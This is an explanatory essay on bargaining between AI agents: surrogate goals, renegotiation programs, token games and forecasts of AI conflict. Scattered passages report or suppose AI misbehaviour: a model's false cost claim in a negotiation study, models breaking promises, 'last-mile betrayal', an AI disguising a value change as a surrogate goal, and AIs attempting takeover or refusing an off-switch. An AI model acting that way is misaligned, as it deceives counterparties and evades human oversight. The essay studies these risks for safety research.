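According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017. A surrogate goal gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann called this harmless target a "honeypot".

Suppose an attacker threatens to destroy a firm's customer records unless its AI agent pays 30. Losing the records would cost the firm 100, and destroying them would cost the attacker 10. The agent pays 80 per cent of the time, and the attacker carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses.

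Now the firm changes its agent to treat a threat to wipe a certain blank disk exactly as seriously as a threat to the records. Wiping the disk would cost the attacker only 9, so the attacker threatens the disk instead. The agent still pays 80 per cent of the time, but when it refuses, the firm loses a blank disk rather than its records.

| | Firm's average loss | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|
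| Threat to the records | 44 | 22 |
| Threat to the blank disk | 24 | 22.2 |

The arrangement works only if the agent gives in about equally often to both threats. If the agent paid only 70 per cent of the time to save the disk, the attacker would average 18.3 and go back to threatening the records. If it paid 90 per cent of the time, the attacker would average 26.1, and the firm could expect more attackers.

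The attacker also has to believe that the agent cares about the disk. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests a cryptographic proof that would reveal the agent's goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat. The agent might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third. Each would have to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the one before, so a long chain could leave the firm much worse off than a single surrogate goal would.

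Private information is a problem here too. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive the two threats are. In the example, if wiping the disk would cost the attacker 15, threatening to wipe it would bring the attacker only 21 on average, and the records would be in danger again.

### Programs that renegotiate

Renegotiation programs offer a second chance after a clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe programs that read each other and then follow these steps:

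1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, bargain in the usual way.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both bargained in the usual way.
3. If that outcome is efficient, keep it.
4. If it is wasteful, compare the fallback that each program proposes. If the two proposals match, and the fallback leaves neither side worse off, adopt it. Otherwise the original outcome stands.

Suppose two programs each demand 60 of 100, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing. If both also propose a fallback of 40 each, they each get 40, which is what either would have received by conceding.

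This fallback leaves 20 unclaimed because an equal split would remove the reason to concede. A side that could count on 50 after a clash would no longer accept 40 from an opponent that demanded 60. It would also demand 60 and collect 50. With a fallback of 40, it gets the same whether it concedes or clashes, so an opponent that demands 60 loses nothing by offering the fallback.

A fallback doesn't have to be peaceful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AIs fail to agree on the values of a successor, and one has committed to set off a doomsday device. Their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without the device.

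Agents might still propose fallbacks that don't match. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list every fallback it would accept, depending on the other program. A shared rule then picks an efficient outcome from those on both lists. Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, each agent does at least as well by including a fallback that guarantees each side at least what it would get in its worst efficient outcome.

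The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the example, it is 40 only if no possible deal gives either side more than 60. If one side could take all 100, an efficient deal could leave the other with nothing, so the guarantee would add nothing when the two sides lose only the deal in a clash. It would still be valuable if each side lost a further 50 in a clash, because it would rule out that loss. The result therefore protects agents much better from disasters than from ordinary failed sales.

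The agents don't need correct expectations about each other's demands, which is a strength because it is doubtful they would have them. Each does need to know what every outcome is worth to both sides, and to be able to read exactly how the other's program would respond to any program it might meet. They must choose their programs independently, and each must be certain that the other's program won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. The result shows only that renegotiating does no harm, so an agent that is otherwise indifferent must also prefer to renegotiate.

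The belief about punishment is the most doubtful of these. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that an opponent has nothing to gain from punishing an agent for offering such a fallback. But the program behind the main result offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same general method. Lukas Finnveden, who contributed to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, has since pointed out that an opponent that is sure of 40 can insist on a better fallback at little risk. Offering the minimum only to opponents that don't do this would probably solve the problem, but the Center says this still needs a formal check.

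### Does cheaper conflict invite higher demands?

If a clash does less harm, agents may demand more. The earlier choice between firm programs, which always demand 60, and yielding programs, which back down after a clash, shows how serious this could be. The table adds a version in which both sides have agreed to take 40 each after a clash.

| Own program | Other program is firm | Other program is yielding |
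|---|---|---|
| Firm, no fallback | 0 | 60 |
| Firm, with fallback | 40 | 60 |
| Yielding | 40 | 50 |

With the fallback, a firm program never does worse than a yielding one and sometimes does better. Two agents that are each 90 per cent sure the other will yield would be firm even without the fallback, so adding it raises their payoffs from 0 to 40. But two agents that are each 70 per cent sure would yield without the fallback and get 50 each, whereas with it both are firm and get 40. Adding the fallback is safe only if the original demands stay the same.

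One reply is to offer the fallback only to opponents whose demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls participation independence. This isn't enough in the example, because the agents that have become firm demand 60 from everyone and so meet that condition. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Under this condition, the moderately confident agents would yield as before and get 50, and the fallback would help only the overconfident ones.

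The Center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. It would be harder to check, because an opponent would need to know why an agent chose its program as well as what the program does.

### Why start from those strategies?

The comparison between the records and the blank disk assumes that the agent would otherwise pay 80 per cent of the time. Perhaps the firm could do better still by convincing attackers that it never pays. They would then have no reason to threaten it, and it would lose nothing instead of 24. Proving that a surrogate goal beats one default strategy doesn't explain why an agent should choose it over every other strategy. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements.

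DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding an improvement that works whatever strategies the agents start with. Oesterheld also discusses having the agent first adopt the surrogate goal, and only then decide whether to commit to refusing threats.

An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before setting its bargaining policy will already care about the disk when it decides how to respond to threats, so it will be about as careful as it was with the records. If it sets its policy first, knowing that threats will soon target a blank disk, it can refuse much more often at no real risk. An attacker that foresaw this would have reason to ignore the disk and keep threatening the records. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

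### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs both require one side to see how the other makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe improvements that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards, so courts or reputation could enforce them. In the three kinds they study, the parties promise not to use certain actions, agree to act on the result of a symbolic game, or prove what they would have done and promise a better outcome instead.

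In the symbolic version, called a token game, each side secretly writes down a move, and then both reveal their moves. The moves themselves have no effect, but the sides have already promised what they will really do after each result. The table shows an example based on Chicken from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
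|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option that the second player would normally never choose. If it concedes completely, it gets 0 and the first player gets 8, a larger total than in any other outcome. With binding payments, they can share the 8. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve, and otherwise they both swerve.

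Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5, so all the differences between payoffs are halved. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the other player is more than five-sixths likely to swerve. The players should therefore dare no more often than before, which answers much of the worry about higher demands. They might still enter more disputes, since disputes are less unpleasant.

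This method can't help when every agreement is worth the same in total, as when two sides divide 100, because there is no extra value to share. The 2026 paper suggests selling an outsider the value that a clash would otherwise destroy. In the game between firm and yielding programs without a fallback, suppose each side is firm 20 per cent of the time, so they clash in 4 per cent of negotiations and average 48 each. They could instead play a token version of the game. If their token demands clash, they still make a real deal, but give the whole 100 to whoever holds a security they sold beforehand. An outsider who expects a clash 4 per cent of the time would pay up to 4 for it. At that price, each side receives 2 from the sale whatever happens, which raises its average to 50.

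This resembles a virtual strike in which the two sides sell the charity's share in advance. Since they get the money whether or not they clash, the money gives neither a reason to be firmer. But the buyer profits from a clash, so it must have no way to cause one. The sides must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Neither side should learn the price until the game is over, because the price would show how likely the buyer thought a clash was.

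### How hard they are to find and how often they exist

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* proves that finding safe improvements is NP-complete under particular assumptions about the delegates, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The 2025 paper finds the same for promises not to use certain actions. In token games, however, a computer can quickly decide whether an improvement exists when the promised outcomes can include lotteries. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies the more general task of working out which games are safe improvements on others. This task is about as hard as the NP-complete problems if any assumptions about how people play are allowed, but an efficient method exists under several natural assumptions.

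The difficulty hardly matters for small games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player, in about 17 hours on a laptop. Their results show how often each method could help.

| Method | Share of games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| Giving delegates different goals | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
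| Token game in which players can also destroy some of their own gains | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but in 33 per cent of all games they allow only one player to gain, and in about 13 per cent they allow both to gain. When only one can gain, the other loses nothing but has little reason to help set up the arrangement. Players who can both gain often prefer different improvements, so they have to bargain over which to use. Payments tend to make this bargaining harder.

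These percentages don't estimate how often the methods would help in real negotiations, because random payoffs are not much like those in a wage dispute or a sale. In a simple dispute over a fixed sum, none of the five methods would help, although a fallback or an outside buyer might.

### Could early choices rule these out?

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks capable AIs will probably discover and adopt safe improvements without help, but worries that AIs or their developers will first make commitments that rule out these improvements. Agents also need to adopt them before a conflict starts, and skill at other tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar bargaining problems. The Center's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements.

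In one of the Center's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when no human could be reached. This scenario is unlikely, and the exception would need careful drafting, since a badly aligned AI might present some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

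Ordinary commitment devices could cause the same problem much sooner. Suppose a selling agent puts up a deposit of 60, which a smart contract destroys if the agent accepts less than 60. The agent later meets a buyer that has also locked in a demand for 60, and both would like to fall back to 40 each. Accepting 40 would cost the seller its deposit and leave it with −20, so the deal fails. The seller could have exempted fallbacks that both sides had registered before the clash. This exemption is easy to include when writing the contract, but may be impossible to add once the contract is running.

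## Forecasting conflict between AI agents

About one in ten large American contract negotiations in the 1970s and 1980s led to a strike. That rate is of little use for forecasting conflict between AI agents, because it reflects the laws, wages and negotiators of one country over two decades. Cramton and Tracy also counted only negotiations that covered at least 1,000 workers who already had a contract, so their figures leave out employers that never recognised a union and firms that closed or moved after failing to agree with one. The remaining employers and unions had all settled with each other at least once before, so they were probably better at reaching agreement than strangers would be.

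The causes of strikes are a better guide to conflict between AI agents than the strike rate itself. Strikes became more common when strikers could easily find other work, and an AI agent should likewise press harder when its principal would lose less from a breakdown. Forecasters can consider how each cause would change if AI agents did the negotiating.

### How each cause might change

| Cause of breakdown | Weaker among AI agents if | Stronger if |
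|---|---|---|
| Private information | Agents can prove their costs and limits | Principals prefer secrecy, or agents bluff freely |
| Incompatible commitments | Each agent sees the other's commitment before its own is final | Commitments become reliable before they become visible |
| Ratification | Principals can approve an exception in seconds | Nobody can reach the principal before an offer expires |
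| Reputation for holding out | Agents have no lasting identity | Thousands of copies share one record |
| Enforcement problems | Software carries out both sides' promises | The balance of power shifts quickly |
| Misjudgement | Agents estimate each other's position well | Separately built agents start from different beliefs |

Checkable disclosure could remove much of the waste caused by private information, but some parties would be better off without it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI can show an attacker whether a defender is strong or weak. The AI discloses strength, because the attacker would take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, cutting the strong defender's payoff from 3 to 0. Silence therefore reveals that a defender is weak. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.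 A buyer who could pay far more than the going price has a similar reason not to give its agent any means of proving its limit.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy in which an agent could reveal its information only if doing so won't make its own outcome worse. Until such tools exist, agents have to rely on each other's word. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 included a false claim about costs. Sonnet also tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it knew its own costs. In a game between two copies of Sonnet, a safeguard blocked the trade and both got nothing.

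Faster offers should reduce the waste from screening, but not the waste from holding out to look stubborn. Faster offers also leave people less time to catch mistakes. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it.

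Mandates set by principals should cause fewer breakdowns than union votes, unless the principals deliberately make themselves unreachable. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Leaving a human in charge doesn't always help. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

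A shared reputation could make holding out much more profitable. The union in the earlier example needed more than five later settlements to recover the cost of a strike. If 10,000 copies of an agent share one reputation, a loss of 10 from one breakdown is outweighed if each copy's next deal improves by more than 0.001. Hammond and colleagues expect reputation to favour cooperation on the whole, partly because an agent that builds a reputation for carrying out threats takes losses when it does so. That argument is weaker for copies because the losses are spread across all of them.

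Agents might instead have too little reputation. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, note that an agent's promises may have little credibility because people can create and end AI agents at will. They tested whether enforced contracts could make up for this. Pairs of language models crossed a board on which each square required a chip of a particular colour, and many players needed their partner's chips to finish. Without contracts, the models broke 32 per cent of their promises to supply chips for a partner's moves. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

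When software carried out the agreed payments automatically, pairs earned 89 per cent of the most they could have earned together, up from 77 per cent. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. Both finished only 46 per cent of the time when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it. The models seemed to rely too much on these contracts and made too few of the further trades they needed.

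Stronger players may have little reason to sign automatic contracts. On boards where one player could finish alone, these contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In another version, where players negotiated over points instead of moves, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Enforcement can therefore prevent broken promises and still leave the parties with good reason to fight over the terms.

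### Would capable agents settle anyway?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even very capable agents might not foresee the waste of conflict and avoid it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) They also warn that a conflict could be terrible for people even if the AIs lost nothing by their own standards. Better bargaining between the AIs would not prevent such a conflict.

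Hammond and colleagues note that intelligence doesn't remove the trade-off between asking for more and risking refusal. They also think AI could help settle disputes, for example by mediating, monitoring agreements or searching more possible deals than people can.

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses the Cuban missile crisis to make a similar case. Both governments would have regarded all-out nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have failed to agree if they used different rules to decide which deals were acceptable, or if they started with different beliefs, so that one side thought its own threat was credible while the other thought it was a bluff.

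These mismatches should be more likely between AIs built by different developers. An agent that often fails to reach deals in training will score badly, so it learns to reach them with its training partners, but those may be nothing like the agents it meets later. Torges compares this with research on take-it-or-leave-it offers in the ultimatum game. Average offers were usually between 42 and 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies of games between people from different cultures have found less cooperation than within a culture, but distrust of strangers could explain that just as well.

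The limited evidence from language models points against Torges's argument. Yao and colleagues found that copies of one model clashed more often than different models did, but they didn't train any agents together, so their experiment tests the argument only indirectly.

Torges doubts that developers can leave the problem to the AIs. Any rule for choosing among deals favours one side, so two AIs that tried to agree on a rule would face another bargaining problem. Today's developers may find it easier to agree, because they don't know which arrangement would favour them in the long run but do know that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone. They could build compatible systems or build a single one together. In a close race, however, each developer might settle on its own approach before seeing the other's.

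The argument from developers' ignorance is sensible, but it should weaken as they gain experience. A company whose agents have negotiated millions of contracts will probably know which bargaining rules suit it.

### Could AIs merge instead?

Some writers expect AIs to coordinate far more easily than people do. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them with two companies that could either trade or merge. Trading companies have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept some missed opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the company serve its owners. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

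*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* proposes that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, which are numerical measures of how good each outcome is. Merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. But an AI that lets humans shut it down could hardly merge with one that doesn't. A developer that insists on keeping control of its AI might therefore have to give up this way of avoiding conflict.

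*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans, which would require people to understand the scans much better than they do now.

Merging also leaves the original bargaining problem in place. Two AIs that want to combine their goals must decide how much weight each set of goals gets, and they could commit to incompatible weights just as they could commit to incompatible prices. A merger could prevent every later dispute between them, but only if they first agreed on the weights.

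### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's account of war to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 and a war would destroy 20. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 70 per cent and the humans put theirs at 60 per cent, the AIs expect 56 from fighting and the humans expect 48. No division of 100 can give both sides that much. If both put their chances at 60 per cent, each expects 48 and a deal is possible, so the two sides can both be somewhat overconfident without going to war.

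Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are likely to disagree widely about how a war between them would go, because nobody has fought one, AI abilities are hard to measure, and people may assume that AIs will always be docile. AIs are also likely to keep getting stronger, which makes it hard for humans to trust a deal struck today. Some deals would also shift power, such as an agreement to let humans keep an off-switch.

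Once a war started, the two sides might find it hard to limit. Human armies have often respected obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians, partly because both armies have something to lose on each side of the line. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property rights or even a territory such as Antarctica.

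The argument about power shifts seems at least as strong for conflict between AIs as for conflict between AIs and people, because any new version of either AI could change which side is ahead. The argument about missing boundaries is weaker for conflict between AIs, since two AIs would have more in common with each other than with people.

One proposal for protecting humans from AIs could make AIs more likely to fight each other. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to organise against humanity. By Torges's reasoning, such AIs would also be less likely to reach deals with one another.

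Even a reliable forecast of peace would not show how people would fare. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if no deal were reached (its disagreement payoff), which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose people had 60 before advanced AI and would be left with 20 after a conflict. A deal that gives them 30 avoids breakdown and wastes nothing, but leaves them with half of what they had. In Mohseni's model, people avoid such losses only if the AI needs what they supply, if they can do it serious harm, or if its goals give enough weight to their welfare.

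### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how commitment and verification could work against each other. Its numbers are invented, not estimated from data. Suppose each of two agents tries to commit to an extreme demand half the time. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and any two successful commitments are incompatible. With probability *s*, the agents see the clash coming in time to avoid it. The chance of breakdown is then

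(0.5*q*)² × (1 − *s*).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*q*) | No clashes seen in time | Half seen in time | 90% seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 2% |

When commitments become three times as reliable, breakdown becomes nine times as common unless verification also improves. To keep the rate at 2 per cent as *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the agents must catch about eight clashes in nine. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether verification improves enough to offset more reliable commitments.

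A rate taken from strikes is also a poor basis for prediction because, in the model, different conditions can produce the same rate. A breakdown rate of 10 per cent could come from commitments that are fairly unreliable (*q* of about 0.63) and that nobody checks, or from very reliable ones that the parties see soon enough half the time. If *q* rose to 1 and *s* stayed the same, breakdown would rise to 25 per cent in the first case but only 12.5 per cent in the second.

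The risk of breakdown depends heavily on the assumption that agents try to commit half the time. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that transparency can both prevent dangerous commitments and encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But in a game of Chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and better visibility lets the agents prevent half of all clashes, but also makes each agent try to commit 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. The chance of breakdown then rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent.

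The formula also assumes that the two agents decide independently, which copies of the same model may not do. If two copies always make the same choice, both try to commit half the time and neither does the rest of the time. With *q* at 0.9 and no verification, their negotiations break down about 40 per cent of the time, twice the rate in the table.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. In the laboratory, students who could commit mostly demanded about half, so their commitments rarely clashed. Agents might also agree in advance on a fallback such as a safe Pareto improvement. The model also doesn't measure how much harm a breakdown does. Clifton expects the possible losses to grow with the agents' capabilities, so a 2 per cent chance of conflict between very powerful systems could be much worse than a 20 per cent chance of a lost sale.

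### Which human cases are comparable?

The best comparison depends on the kind of agent. For software that haggles over goods, bargaining on eBay is a closer match than strikes. Strikes are a better match for agents that depend on each other and renew their terms every few years. For powerful systems that no court can control, crises between states are probably the closest match, although they are rare and each one is different.

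Selection affects these cases too, because if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in a large nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to record it. A simple count of wars would also treat the crisis as a success, although the two governments came close to disaster.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful rivals with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. That is a fair reason not to assume the worst. But the rivals we can observe today are the ones that survived, and animals can't lock themselves into a threat the way software might.

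AI agents will soon have long track records, which should be far more informative than labour history about routine trade. But DiGiovanni warns that these records may be a poor guide to high-stakes bargaining. Reid and colleagues describe a tactic called "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then breaks its word when the stakes are highest. An agent that kept 1,000 promises worth 10 each and then broke one worth 50,000 would have an almost perfect record but would have done far more harm than good.

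### Signs that would change the forecast

The most useful indicator is whether agents can check each other's commitments before their own become final. Breakdown would be less likely if marketplaces recorded binding demands and showed them to both sides in time, and more likely if deposits locked instantly and the other side discovered them only afterwards. It would also help if commitment contracts routinely exempted fallbacks that both sides had registered.

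Torges suggests that developers test their agents against one another's before release. The tests would be most informative if the agents could lock in demands. If agents from several companies still settled almost every time, even with large sums at stake, we would have good reason to expect less conflict. A rule that each new system must work with existing ones could also help, but Torges warns that it might encourage developers to rush to release their systems first so that others have to adapt.

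Legal changes would also affect the risk of conflict. Clifton observes that the law doesn't usually let someone who makes a threat arrange to go to prison for failing to carry it out. If courts and regulators let AI agents put down a deposit that they would lose by not carrying out a threat, extortion would become easier. Rules that keep people in charge of the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, would limit the damage from a mistaken commitment.

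The pace of AI progress also affects the forecast. Goldstein's reasoning implies that sudden jumps in one side's abilities are more dangerous than steady growth, because they give the side falling behind a reason to act early. Two developers whose systems improved at about the same rate would have less to fear from waiting than two that kept overtaking each other by large margins.
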